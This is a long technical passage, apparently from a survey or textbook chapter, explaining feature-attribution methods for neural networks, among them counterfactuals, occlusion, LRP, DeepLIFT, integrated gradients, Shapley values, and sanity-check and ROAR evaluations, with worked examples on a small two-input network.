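The choice of distance mattered when Wachter and colleagues tested a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data contained only 0 for "white" and 1 for "black". When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned impossible grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the scaled absolute distance, only the exam score changed, except that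 race also changed for both black students in the sample. Wachter and colleagues treat these changes in race as evidence that the predictions depended on it. They warn that race may still have mattered even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

For the small network at (2, 1), a target of 0.5 requires x1 + x2 = 0.5. The points (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and all those between them meet this condition, and they are equally close in unscaled absolute distance. All of them lower both features, so a counterfactual reveals the redundancy that single removals miss, but it doesn't divide the credit between the features. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because the nearest one may require a change they cannot make.

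The person who receives the explanation doesn't see inside the "black box" of their title, but the search for that explanation uses the model's gradients. The search starts from several random points to avoid getting stuck, so the number of runs is not fixed in advance. The table compares the numbers of runs, not counting the single run on the original input.

| Method | Runs of the network for one explanation | Needs gradients |
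|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 441, with a 64-pixel square and steps of 8 pixels | No |
| LIME | 5,000 in its designers' timing; 1,000 when Petsiuk and colleagues ran it | No |
| Prediction difference analysis | About 462,000 | No |
| Learned masks | 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | Yes |
| RISE | 4,000 for VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet-50 | No |
| Counterfactual explanation | One forward and one backward pass per step, from several starting points | Yes, in the original version |

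Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, place LIME among "traditional" methods, which they say cannot estimate how altering a feature would change a prediction. This seems too strong, because LIME alters features and reruns the model thousands of times. But it doesn't account for how features affect one another outside the model. Someone who changes jobs to earn £45,000 may also lose a long record with one employer, which may count against them in the bank's model. Wachter and colleagues also leave out such connections, arguing that an accurate causal model would be extremely hard to build and to explain to the public.

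Wachter and colleagues are much less confident about counterfactuals for images. The smallest change that alters an image classifier's answer is usually an adversarial perturbation, a pattern too faint for a person to see, like the one that made a classifier label a picture of a cat and a dog "airliner". The altered image meets the definition of a counterfactual but gives a person no useful information. Wachter and colleagues suggest that it lies slightly outside the space of real images, and they want more research on that space before anyone relies on counterfactuals for images.

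### What to put in place of a removed feature

Removing a pixel means giving it another value, and the result depends on the value chosen. In the small network, replacing both features with 0.5 instead of 0 leaves the output at 1, because they still add up to 1. The features would then look irrelevant even when removed together.

The replacement may also create an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. Suppose no X-ray in the training data had a grey square on it, and placing one over part of an X-ray lowers the score for "malignant". The square may have hidden a tumour. But training did not determine the output for such images, so the drop may instead be an artefact of the square, either because its edges resemble an implant or for some other reason that would not apply to an ordinary X-ray.

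| Replacement | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or another constant | Removes all detail in the region | Creates sharp edges, and the constant may have a meaning of its own (black on an X-ray looks like air) |
| Blur | Creates few new edges | Leaves colours and rough shapes, which may be enough to recognise the object |
| Noise | Removes the original detail | Adds contrasts that are rare in photographs |
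| Sample from other data | Uses realistic content | May not fit its surroundings, and takes several runs to average |
| Generated infill | Fits its surroundings | May restore the evidence it was supposed to remove |

Filling the removed pixels with a constant colour can mislead a classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon" with high probability because of the outline alone. Blur avoids this, but they found that blurring a small region often removes too little, since a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues had replaced the grey square with noise (random pixel values) by 2014. Fong and Vedaldi found that noise and constant colours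 produced artefacts more easily than blur.

The conditional sampling of Zintgraf and colleagues is a simple form of generated infill. A more powerful generator could fill a larger gap convincingly, but this makes the balloon-and-sky problem worse. If it replaces a dog's hidden face with another plausible dog's face, the "dog" score hardly changes, and the face appears not to matter. A better test of whether the classifier used the face would be a realistic image with no dog's face in it, but a generator that follows the surroundings will rarely produce one.

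Fong and Vedaldi call artefacts informative because they are facts about the network, but their aim was to explain how a network behaves on ordinary images. It is a mistake to use the network's output for an X-ray with a grey square to explain why it classified the intact X-ray as malignant.

One check is to repeat the experiment with different replacements. Fong and Vedaldi learned their masks using blur, simplified them, and applied them to 5,000 images with blur, noise and a constant colour. All three lowered the class scores quickly, so the masks' effect did not depend only on some peculiarity of blur. An artefact is therefore less likely but still possible, because all three kinds of edited image differ from ordinary photographs. A more thorough remedy is to train the network on such images, either by retraining it after the removal or by including masked inputs from the start. However,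 retraining produces a second network, which may rely on different features from the original.

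## Dividing the output among the input features (2015–2017)

Another family of methods gives each input feature a share of the output. Shares may be negative, but they must add up to a specified total, usually the output for the input minus the output for a baseline. Attributions that add up to this difference satisfy completeness. For the network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the total is 1, which the four best-known methods divide in three different ways.

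Shares that add up are useful partly because one can sum them over groups of features. Montavon and colleagues describe a study that measured how much an image classifier relied on an object's surroundings by summing the shares of the pixels inside the box around the object and, separately, those outside it. Summing the gradients in each region would not measure that reliance.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

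Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in 2015. The procedure treats the output score as relevance and passes it back layer by layer to the input. Each unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, so the total stays the same from output to input. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out.

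The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each of its inputs contributed to its weighted sum. If input i has the value x_i and reaches unit j through the weight w_ij, its contribution is z_ij = x_i · w_ij, and its relevance is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

A unit's weighted sum usually includes a constant, called the bias. The calculation below treats the bias as one more contributor, and any relevance assigned to it stays there.

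1. At (2, 1) the output is 1, so the relevance to distribute is 1.
2. The output is the sum of the constant 1 and −1 times the hidden unit's activation, which is 0. The constant therefore gets all the relevance and the hidden unit gets 0.
3. The hidden unit has nothing to pass on, so x1 and x2 each get 0.

The total relevance is conserved, but all of it goes to a constant that is the same for every input, so the features' shares add up to 0 instead of 1.

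At (0.2, 0.3), where the output has not levelled off, the same rule gives the features 0.2 and 0.3. Each share is the gradient, 1, multiplied by the feature's value. Shrikumar and colleagues report that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, the original LRP rules always give the gradient times the input, up to a scaling factor. LRP in this form therefore has the same problem with saturation as the gradient.

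In a ReLU network without biases, the products of each feature's gradient and value do add up to the output. Doubling the input doubles the output, so the output has no bend along the straight line from zero to the input. In the small network, by contrast, doubling (2, 1) leaves the output at 1.

The basic rule also produces very large shares when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 has two inputs that contribute 3 and −2.99. Their sum is 0.01, so their shares are 300 and −299. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 27.3 and −27.2. The map has less extreme values, but the shares now add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost. The epsilon rule also does not help at (2, 1), because the hidden unit's contribution is still 0.

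The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes further rules, including one that amplifies positive contributions. Practitioners often apply different rules to different layers, which, according to the survey, produces more faithful maps than any single rule. Because the rules vary, the name "LRP" doesn't specify an explanation unless the rules are also listed.

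### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences instead of values. The user chooses a baseline, called the reference input in DeepLIFT, and runs the network on it to get a reference activation for every unit. The method then explains the difference between each unit's actual activation and its reference activation.

For each connection, DeepLIFT computes a multiplier, which is the contribution to the change in the output divided by the change in the input. A multiplier resembles a gradient, but it is computed over the whole change from the reference to the input. The method multiplies the multipliers along each path through the network and adds the products, as backpropagation does with gradients. At a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

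| Quantity | At (0, 0) | At (2, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU, 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Hidden activation | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier at the ReLU is −1/−3 = 1/3. The connections before and after it each have a weight of −1, so the multiplier from either feature to the output is (−1) · (1/3) · (−1) = 1/3. Since x1 changed by 2 and x2 by 1, their contributions are 2/3 and 1/3.

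DeepLIFT's result differs from LRP's because the two methods compare the hidden unit's activation with different values. Shrikumar and colleagues, and later Lundberg and Lee, observed that LRP amounts to DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to 0. At (2, 1) the hidden unit's activation is also 0, so under LRP there is no difference to explain. DeepLIFT compares that activation with 1, its value when the input is (0, 0).

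The Rescale rule can still give no credit to a feature that matters. Take a network that computes the smaller of two inputs as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). For the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), the ReLU outputs 0 both times, so its multiplier is 0 and x1 gets all the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately. It averages the effect of adding each influence before the other and after it. In this example, x1 adds 1 to the ReLU's input and x2 subtracts 3. Adding x1's contribution first raises the ReLU's output by 1, and adding it last has no effect, so its average effect is 0.5. The average effect of x2's contribution is −0.5. Because the network subtracts the ReLU's output from x1, x1 gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x2 gets 0.5.

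They tested this on artificial DNA sequences into which they had inserted short patterns called motifs. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences that contained two particular motifs, which resembles taking the smaller of two inputs because both must be present. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule alone, integrated gradients, and the gradient times the input all sometimes gave one of the motifs no positive credit. Using RevealCancel in the later, fully connected part of the network corrected this. The experiment is persuasive because the researchers had inserted the motifs themselves and knew that both mattered.

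In a second test, the researchers erased up to 20% of the pixels of a handwritten digit to make a classifier identify it as a different digit. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel changed the scores more than erasing those chosen by the other backpropagation methods. Integrated gradients did about as well as multiplying the gradient by the input. The researchers took this as a sign that saturation is uncommon on such images.

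### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients. Instead of one gradient at the input, the method averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies each average by how far that feature moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the small network, the line consists of the points (2α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The features add up to 3α, so the gradient is 1 for both features until α reaches 1/3, and 0 after that. The average gradient is therefore 1/3 for each, and the attributions are 2 · 1/3 = 2/3 and 1 · 1/3 = 1/3.

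Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum, over all features, of the feature's gradient times its speed. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in the output, and each feature's part of the integral is its attribution.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. Completeness provides a way to check whether there are enough points. With 20 points, the small network's attributions are 0.6 and 0.3, and their total of 0.9 is too low, so the program needs more points. With 100 points, the attributions are 0.66 and 0.33.

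The method also helped find mistakes. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers investigated and found a flaw in the architecture that prevented it from distinguishing those atoms. The flaw was visible in the design, so confirming it didn't require trusting the attributions. In a model that classified questions by the type of answer they required, the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

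### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients mainly by its axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method should have.

| Axiom | Requirement | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline | Gradient maps |
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution | Gradient maps, on the flat part of a function |
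| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets 0 | LRP, under some rules |
| Linearity | If a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions | Learned masks |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | DeepLIFT |
| Symmetry | Two features with interchangeable roles, and equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions | Changing the features one at a time, in a fixed order |

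Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, it has to account for the whole change.

To show that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues compared two networks:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

They give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with the reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule nevertheless gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. It agreed with DeepLIFT on the small network because that network has only a single nonlinear step. (They list LRP as failing this test too, but if biases keep their shares, as in the calculation above, the basic rule gives 3 and −1 for both.)

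Whether this counts against DeepLIFT depends on what the explanation is for. Sundararajan and colleagues want to explain how outputs depend on inputs, which is the same for f and g. But f and g compute the output differently, so someone who wants to understand the process inside the network could reasonably expect a different explanation for each.

Any curved path from the baseline to the input also gives a complete set of attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among methods that use a single path, only the straight line preserves symmetry. The restriction to a single path is important because, as they acknowledged, some averages over several paths satisfy the same axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.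 They offer four new sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, though again only within a class of methods.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the amount their arrival adds to the winnings. Each player's share depends on the order in which they join, so Shapley averaged the shares over all possible orders. When the rule is applied to a neural network, the input features are the players and the output is the winnings.

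With two features, there are only two orders. If x1 comes first, it raises the small network's output from 0 to 1, and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 comes first, the contributions are reversed. Averaged over the two orders, each feature contributes 1/2.

For M features, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

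where S runs over every set that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. In the small network, S can be empty or contain just the other feature. Both weights are 1/2, so the sum for x1 is 1/2 · (1 − 0) + 1/2 · (1 − 1) = 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this rule to connect methods that had seemed unrelated. They pointed out that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three earlier methods based on Shapley's rule all describe the output as a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature that is present. Within this class, they proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties:

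- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution does not fall.

An exact calculation needs the network's output for all 2^M sets of features, which is about a million sets for 20 features and too many to compute for the pixels of a photograph. The simplest way to approximate it is to average over randomly sampled orders. In the small network, each sampled order gives x1 either 1 or 0, so the average of 100 orders is typically off by about 0.05. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each order requires 10,000 runs of the network.

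Lundberg and Lee's alternative, Kernel SHAP, estimates all the values at once. Like LIME, it removes random groups of features and fits a linear model to the outputs, but it weights a group z with |z| features present by

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

where C(M, |z|) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite if all features are present or none are, so the linear model has to be exact in those two cases. For the small network, this fixes the constant at 0 and makes the two coefficients add up to 1. The two remaining combinations both have an output of 1 and count equally, so the best fit minimises (1 − φ1)² + (1 − φ2)², which gives 1/2 and 1/2. The unweighted linear fit gave the same coefficients, but it was wrong both with all features present and with none. The new weights also remove the need to choose LIME's σ, on which its answer depended so heavily.

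Lundberg and Lee gave the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to Shapley values in which v(S) is the expected output given only the features in S. They also reported that these values match human intuition better than several alternatives do, but this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The phrase "knowing only the features in S" can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a model's output is simply x1, the average of x1 is 0, and x2 always equals x1 in the data. The input is (1, 1). Under the first interpretation, knowing either feature reveals the other, so the expected output is 1 given either one, and each gets 1/2. The model never uses x2, so this breaks the dummy axiom. Under the second, which programs usually use, missing features are filled in from other data as if the features were independent. Then x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0, but the calculation runs the model on combinations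 that never occur, such as (1, −1). According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers disagree about which version to prefer. The second seems better for explaining what a network computes, since it gives no credit to features that the network ignores.

Some kinds of model also have faster versions. Sarpong and Commey describe one that is exact for collections of decision trees. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that DeepSHAP, a version for neural networks, approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT's results over many baselines. The attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines.

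### Why complete methods disagree

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | One forward and one backward pass |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | The same, plus one run on the reference |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 20 to 300 gradients |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2^M runs, or fewer with sampling |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness and use the same baseline here, but they divide the 1 differently because they take different routes from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients moves both features at once, and x1 moves twice as fast, so it supplies two thirds of the rise before the output levels off. Shapley's rule switches each feature fully on in turn, so it uses only the outputs at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). x1 and x2 are interchangeable in those four outputs,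 so it credits them equally.

The symmetry axiom does not settle the matter, because it means something different in each theory. For Shapley values, it applies to any two features that have the same effect when switched on. For integrated gradients, the features must also have equal values, and here the values are 2 and 1. At (1, 1), both methods would give each feature 1/2.

Consistency does not settle the choice either. Consider a second network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1/2 − x2). It has the same outputs as the original for all four combinations, so consistency requires the same attributions for both networks. Shapley values meet this requirement. Integrated gradients violates it, giving 2/3 and 1/3 for the original but 1/2 and 1/2 for the new network. However, the networks do differ between those combinations. When x2 is 0, the output reaches its maximum at x1 = 1 in the original but only at x1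 = 2 in the new one. A defender of integrated gradients can reply that an explanation should reflect this difference. The axioms show exactly what a user gives up by choosing either method, but the user still has to decide between them.

### The case for axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because, they report, every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish errors in the explanation method from flaws in the classifier or artefacts of the test. Suppose a heatmap for a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf highlights the leaf. The method may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the classifier relies on leaves. Deleting the highlighted pixels and seeing the score fall doesn't settle this, since the edit itself may have caused the fall.

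An axiom can be used to judge a method without knowing the correct explanation. If only one feature differs between two inputs and the output changes, a method that gives that feature 0 is mistaken, whatever the network or its training data. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom also covers every network that meets the proof's assumptions, whereas a benchmark covers only the networks tested. Completeness also puts the attributions in the same unit as the output. If a model sets insurance premiums, the attributions are amounts of money that add up to the difference between the customer's premium and the baseline premium.

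This is a strong argument for rejecting methods that break an axiom the user cares about, but a weaker one for any particular method that remains. Completeness alone rules out very little, because a program that divided the total among the features at random would satisfy it.

Completeness can make attributions harder to compare. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a probability that depends on the sum of two features and is 0.5 when both are 0. If x1 is 50 and x2 is 0, the probability is practically 1 and x1 gets the whole increase of 0.5. If both features are 100, the probability is still practically 1, so each gets only 0.25. The attribution to x1 has halved although x1 has doubled. They recommend explaining the logit, which has no upper limit, instead of the probability.

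### The choice of baseline

The most common objection to these methods is that the attributions depend on the baseline. With (0, 1) as the baseline instead of (0, 0), the small network's output is 1 at both ends of the path, and integrated gradients gives 0 to both features. Sarpong and Commey cite work on image classifiers in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most attributions. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the input gets 0 because its value doesn't change along the path. If a network diagnoses a collapsed lung from a black region of an X-ray, that region will be blank in the explanation.

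Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. A low score alone is not enough, because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope may also score zero for "elephant", and attributions measured against it would reflect the microscope as well. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against, and in some cases average over several references.

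Their advice leads to the standard reply that the baseline determines which contrast is being explained. Why the output is 1 rather than 0, its value with neither feature, is a different question from what x1 = 2 added once x2 was already 1, and the answer to the second question is "nothing". Sarpong and Commey therefore count baseline dependence as a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unnamed or present the result as the only correct one.

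The reply works well when somebody has a particular contrast in mind. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may well want a comparison with a typical successful one. The reply is less convincing for an X-ray, because no doctor wants to know why the network's output differs from its output for a black rectangle. Here the baseline is meant to represent absence, and choosing one is difficult for the same reason as choosing a replacement value for occlusion. The points between the baseline and the input raise a similar problem. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that the mixed inputs used for Shapley values might cause artefacts because they look like nothing in the training data, but the dimmed photographs on their own straight line can also look like nothing in the training data. Stating the contrast also doesn't settle the choice between 2/3 and 1/2, since both answers use the baseline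 (0, 0).

### Transformers

Researchers developed these methods largely for networks in which each layer computes weighted sums and applies a simple function to each result. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use attention, in which each position in a text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The network computes these weights from each input, so attention multiplies one activation by another.

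A product is awkward to divide among its factors. Sarpong and Commey use f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 at (1, 1) as an example of disagreement between baselines. The gradient times the input gives 1 to each factor, which adds up to 2 although the output is only 1. Integrated gradients gives 1/2 and 1/2 from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from (1, 0). Attention multiplies information by weights, so any propagation rule for it has to divide the credit between the two.

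Sarpong and Commey point to studies in which very different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions, which casts doubt on using the weights themselves as an explanation. The weights also leave out the rest of the network. Sarpong and Commey name two methods that have become standard instead. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace how information could have flowed from each word, but it still considers only attention. Transformer relevance propagation extends LRP by passing the score of the chosen class back through both the attention layers and the other layers. It restores conservation of the total at each layer, though this does not show that the rule divided each product correctly.

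Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem. A generated text is not a single number, so users must first choose whether to explain the score of one word, the probability of the whole answer or something else. The features might be words, sentences or retrieved documents. Integrated gradients also takes a lot of computation when each of its steps requires a pass through an enormous network.

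### A taxonomy and a checklist

Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind depends on some of these five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to follow, which altered inputs to try, and what quantity to conserve when passing credit back through the network. Integrated gradients depends mainly on the reference and the path, LIME on the altered inputs, and LRP on the conservation rule. They propose ten things that anyone publishing attributions should report.

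| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how the map displays it; the baseline |
| The method | What absence means, or how the altered inputs were made; the path or sampling scheme; which axioms hold; the approximation error and any random seeds |
| The evidence | Whether the attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised; a measure of faithfulness or stability; known failures that may apply |

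For integrated gradients on the small network, one sentence can cover most of this: the attributions explain the raw output at (2, 1) relative to (0, 0), were calculated using 100 points on the straight line between them, and add up to 0.99 instead of 1. A reader could then repeat the calculation and see why Shapley values differ.

The checklist is a proposal, and the survey is a conceptual comparison without new experiments. Its classifications also need checking, because one table lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation-invariant and another makes this conditional. The networks f and g above are a counterexample to the first claim. The survey also cites an impossibility theorem that limits what complete and linear methods can reveal about a model, no matter how carefully users report the results.

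Sarpong and Commey also argue that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only if both methods rest on the same choices, which seems slightly too strict. If we know the choices behind each method, we can learn something from both answers for the small network. The Shapley values are equal because either feature alone is enough to bring the output to 1, and the integrated gradients are unequal because x1 contributes more of the rise when both features increase together.

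## Testing whether the explanations are true of the model (2017–2026)

For years, the usual evidence for a heatmap method was a set of convincing pictures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that such pictures are weak evidence by comparing heatmaps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, even though an edge detector uses no classifier or training data and so can't explain a classifier's decision. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" may well mistake it for an explanation.

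Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a bad classifier. Some later tests avoid this problem by checking something easier, namely whether the explanation changes when the model changes and stays much the same when the input barely changes.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers. They worked back from the output towards the input in 17 stages, recomputing the heatmaps after each one. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on that learning.

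The main measure for comparing two maps was the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how the pixels rank in each map. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none | Fail |
| Guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM | Almost none | Fail |
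| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | The outline of the object remains, but the signs are scrambled | Mixed |

The mixed result comes from multiplying by the input. Suppose an image has eight pixels, four black (0) and four white (1). On the white pixels, the trained network's gradients are 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the randomised network's are 1, −2, 2 and −1. Multiplying by the input leaves these values unchanged and sets every black pixel to 0, whatever its gradient. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0. But if the maps show absolute values, as heatmaps often do, both contain the same white shape on a black background, and the correlation rises to 0.78. An analyst judging by eye could mistake the randomised network's map for the trained network's.

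Edges can appear for a similar reason. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on the filter and on which nearby ReLUs are active. The same ReLUs are active throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near an edge, even when the weights are random.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed considerably from those of a normally trained network. Guided backpropagation's maps also changed, but they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. If a method produced the same map for a CT scan after the training diagnoses had been shuffled, it would explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

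Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and output the resulting noise would pass both. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

Whether a method passes the test also depends on the similarity measure. Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 changed according to rank correlation. But Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps' scores on SSIM, which measures whether two pictures have the same visual structure, were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier and found more similarity with Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, than with rank correlation. None of these measures is obviously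 the right one, because nobody has settled how different two maps must be to count as different explanations.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that randomising the weights changes the maps from every method it tested that leaves the backward pass unaltered, including DeepLIFT. But it raised another objection, suggesting that random weights may make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change because of the added noise, even if it had never shown much of what the network learned.

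The difficulty of the task may also affect the result. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised a simple network for synthetic images, and all the methods it compared passed, so the test could not distinguish between them. This is only weak evidence, since those methods might also have passed on a harder task. Guided backpropagation still fails despite these replies, because its maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset in the original study.

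### Removing pixels and retraining

A more demanding test is whether the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest are the important ones. One could delete them and see how far accuracy falls, but the edited images would be unlike those the network was trained on, and accuracy might fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of their classifier, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on images edited in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall had therefore come from the unfamiliar look of the images, and the remaining 10% of the pixels was enough to classify most of them correctly.

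Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the edited images, and average their accuracy on the edited test images.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after random removal.

If the heatmaps mark the important pixels, removing those pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. The table shows the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed.

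| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal here, and results were similar for photographs of birds and of food. Guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On the bird photographs, removing the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest lowered accuracy only from 66.65% to 65.02%, whereas removing 90% at random lowered it to 38.12%.

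Like SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad compute gradients on noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random on all three datasets.

A method that does worse than random must contain some information, since reversing its order would do better. The methods probably did worse than random because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive value to the most negative. After removing 90%, they were left with the pixels with the most negative gradients, which also affect the output strongly. When they squared the three basic methods' values before ranking, all three did slightly better than random. The finding that gradients are worse than random therefore applies to signed rankings. For maps that show absolute values, as many do, the fairer conclusion is that they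 are barely better than random.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmaps were meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information. Hooker and colleagues try to detect such redundancy by removing more and more pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

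They also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the 12 useless features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

This example can also be used against ROAR. All the features contained some of the same random noise, and the least-squares model in the experiment would normally use the "useless" features to cancel that noise in the informative ones. The original model therefore did rely on the "useless" features, which is why its accuracy fell when they were removed. ROAR shows which features contain information that a network of this kind could learn to use, but this is only indirect evidence of what one trained network used on one input.

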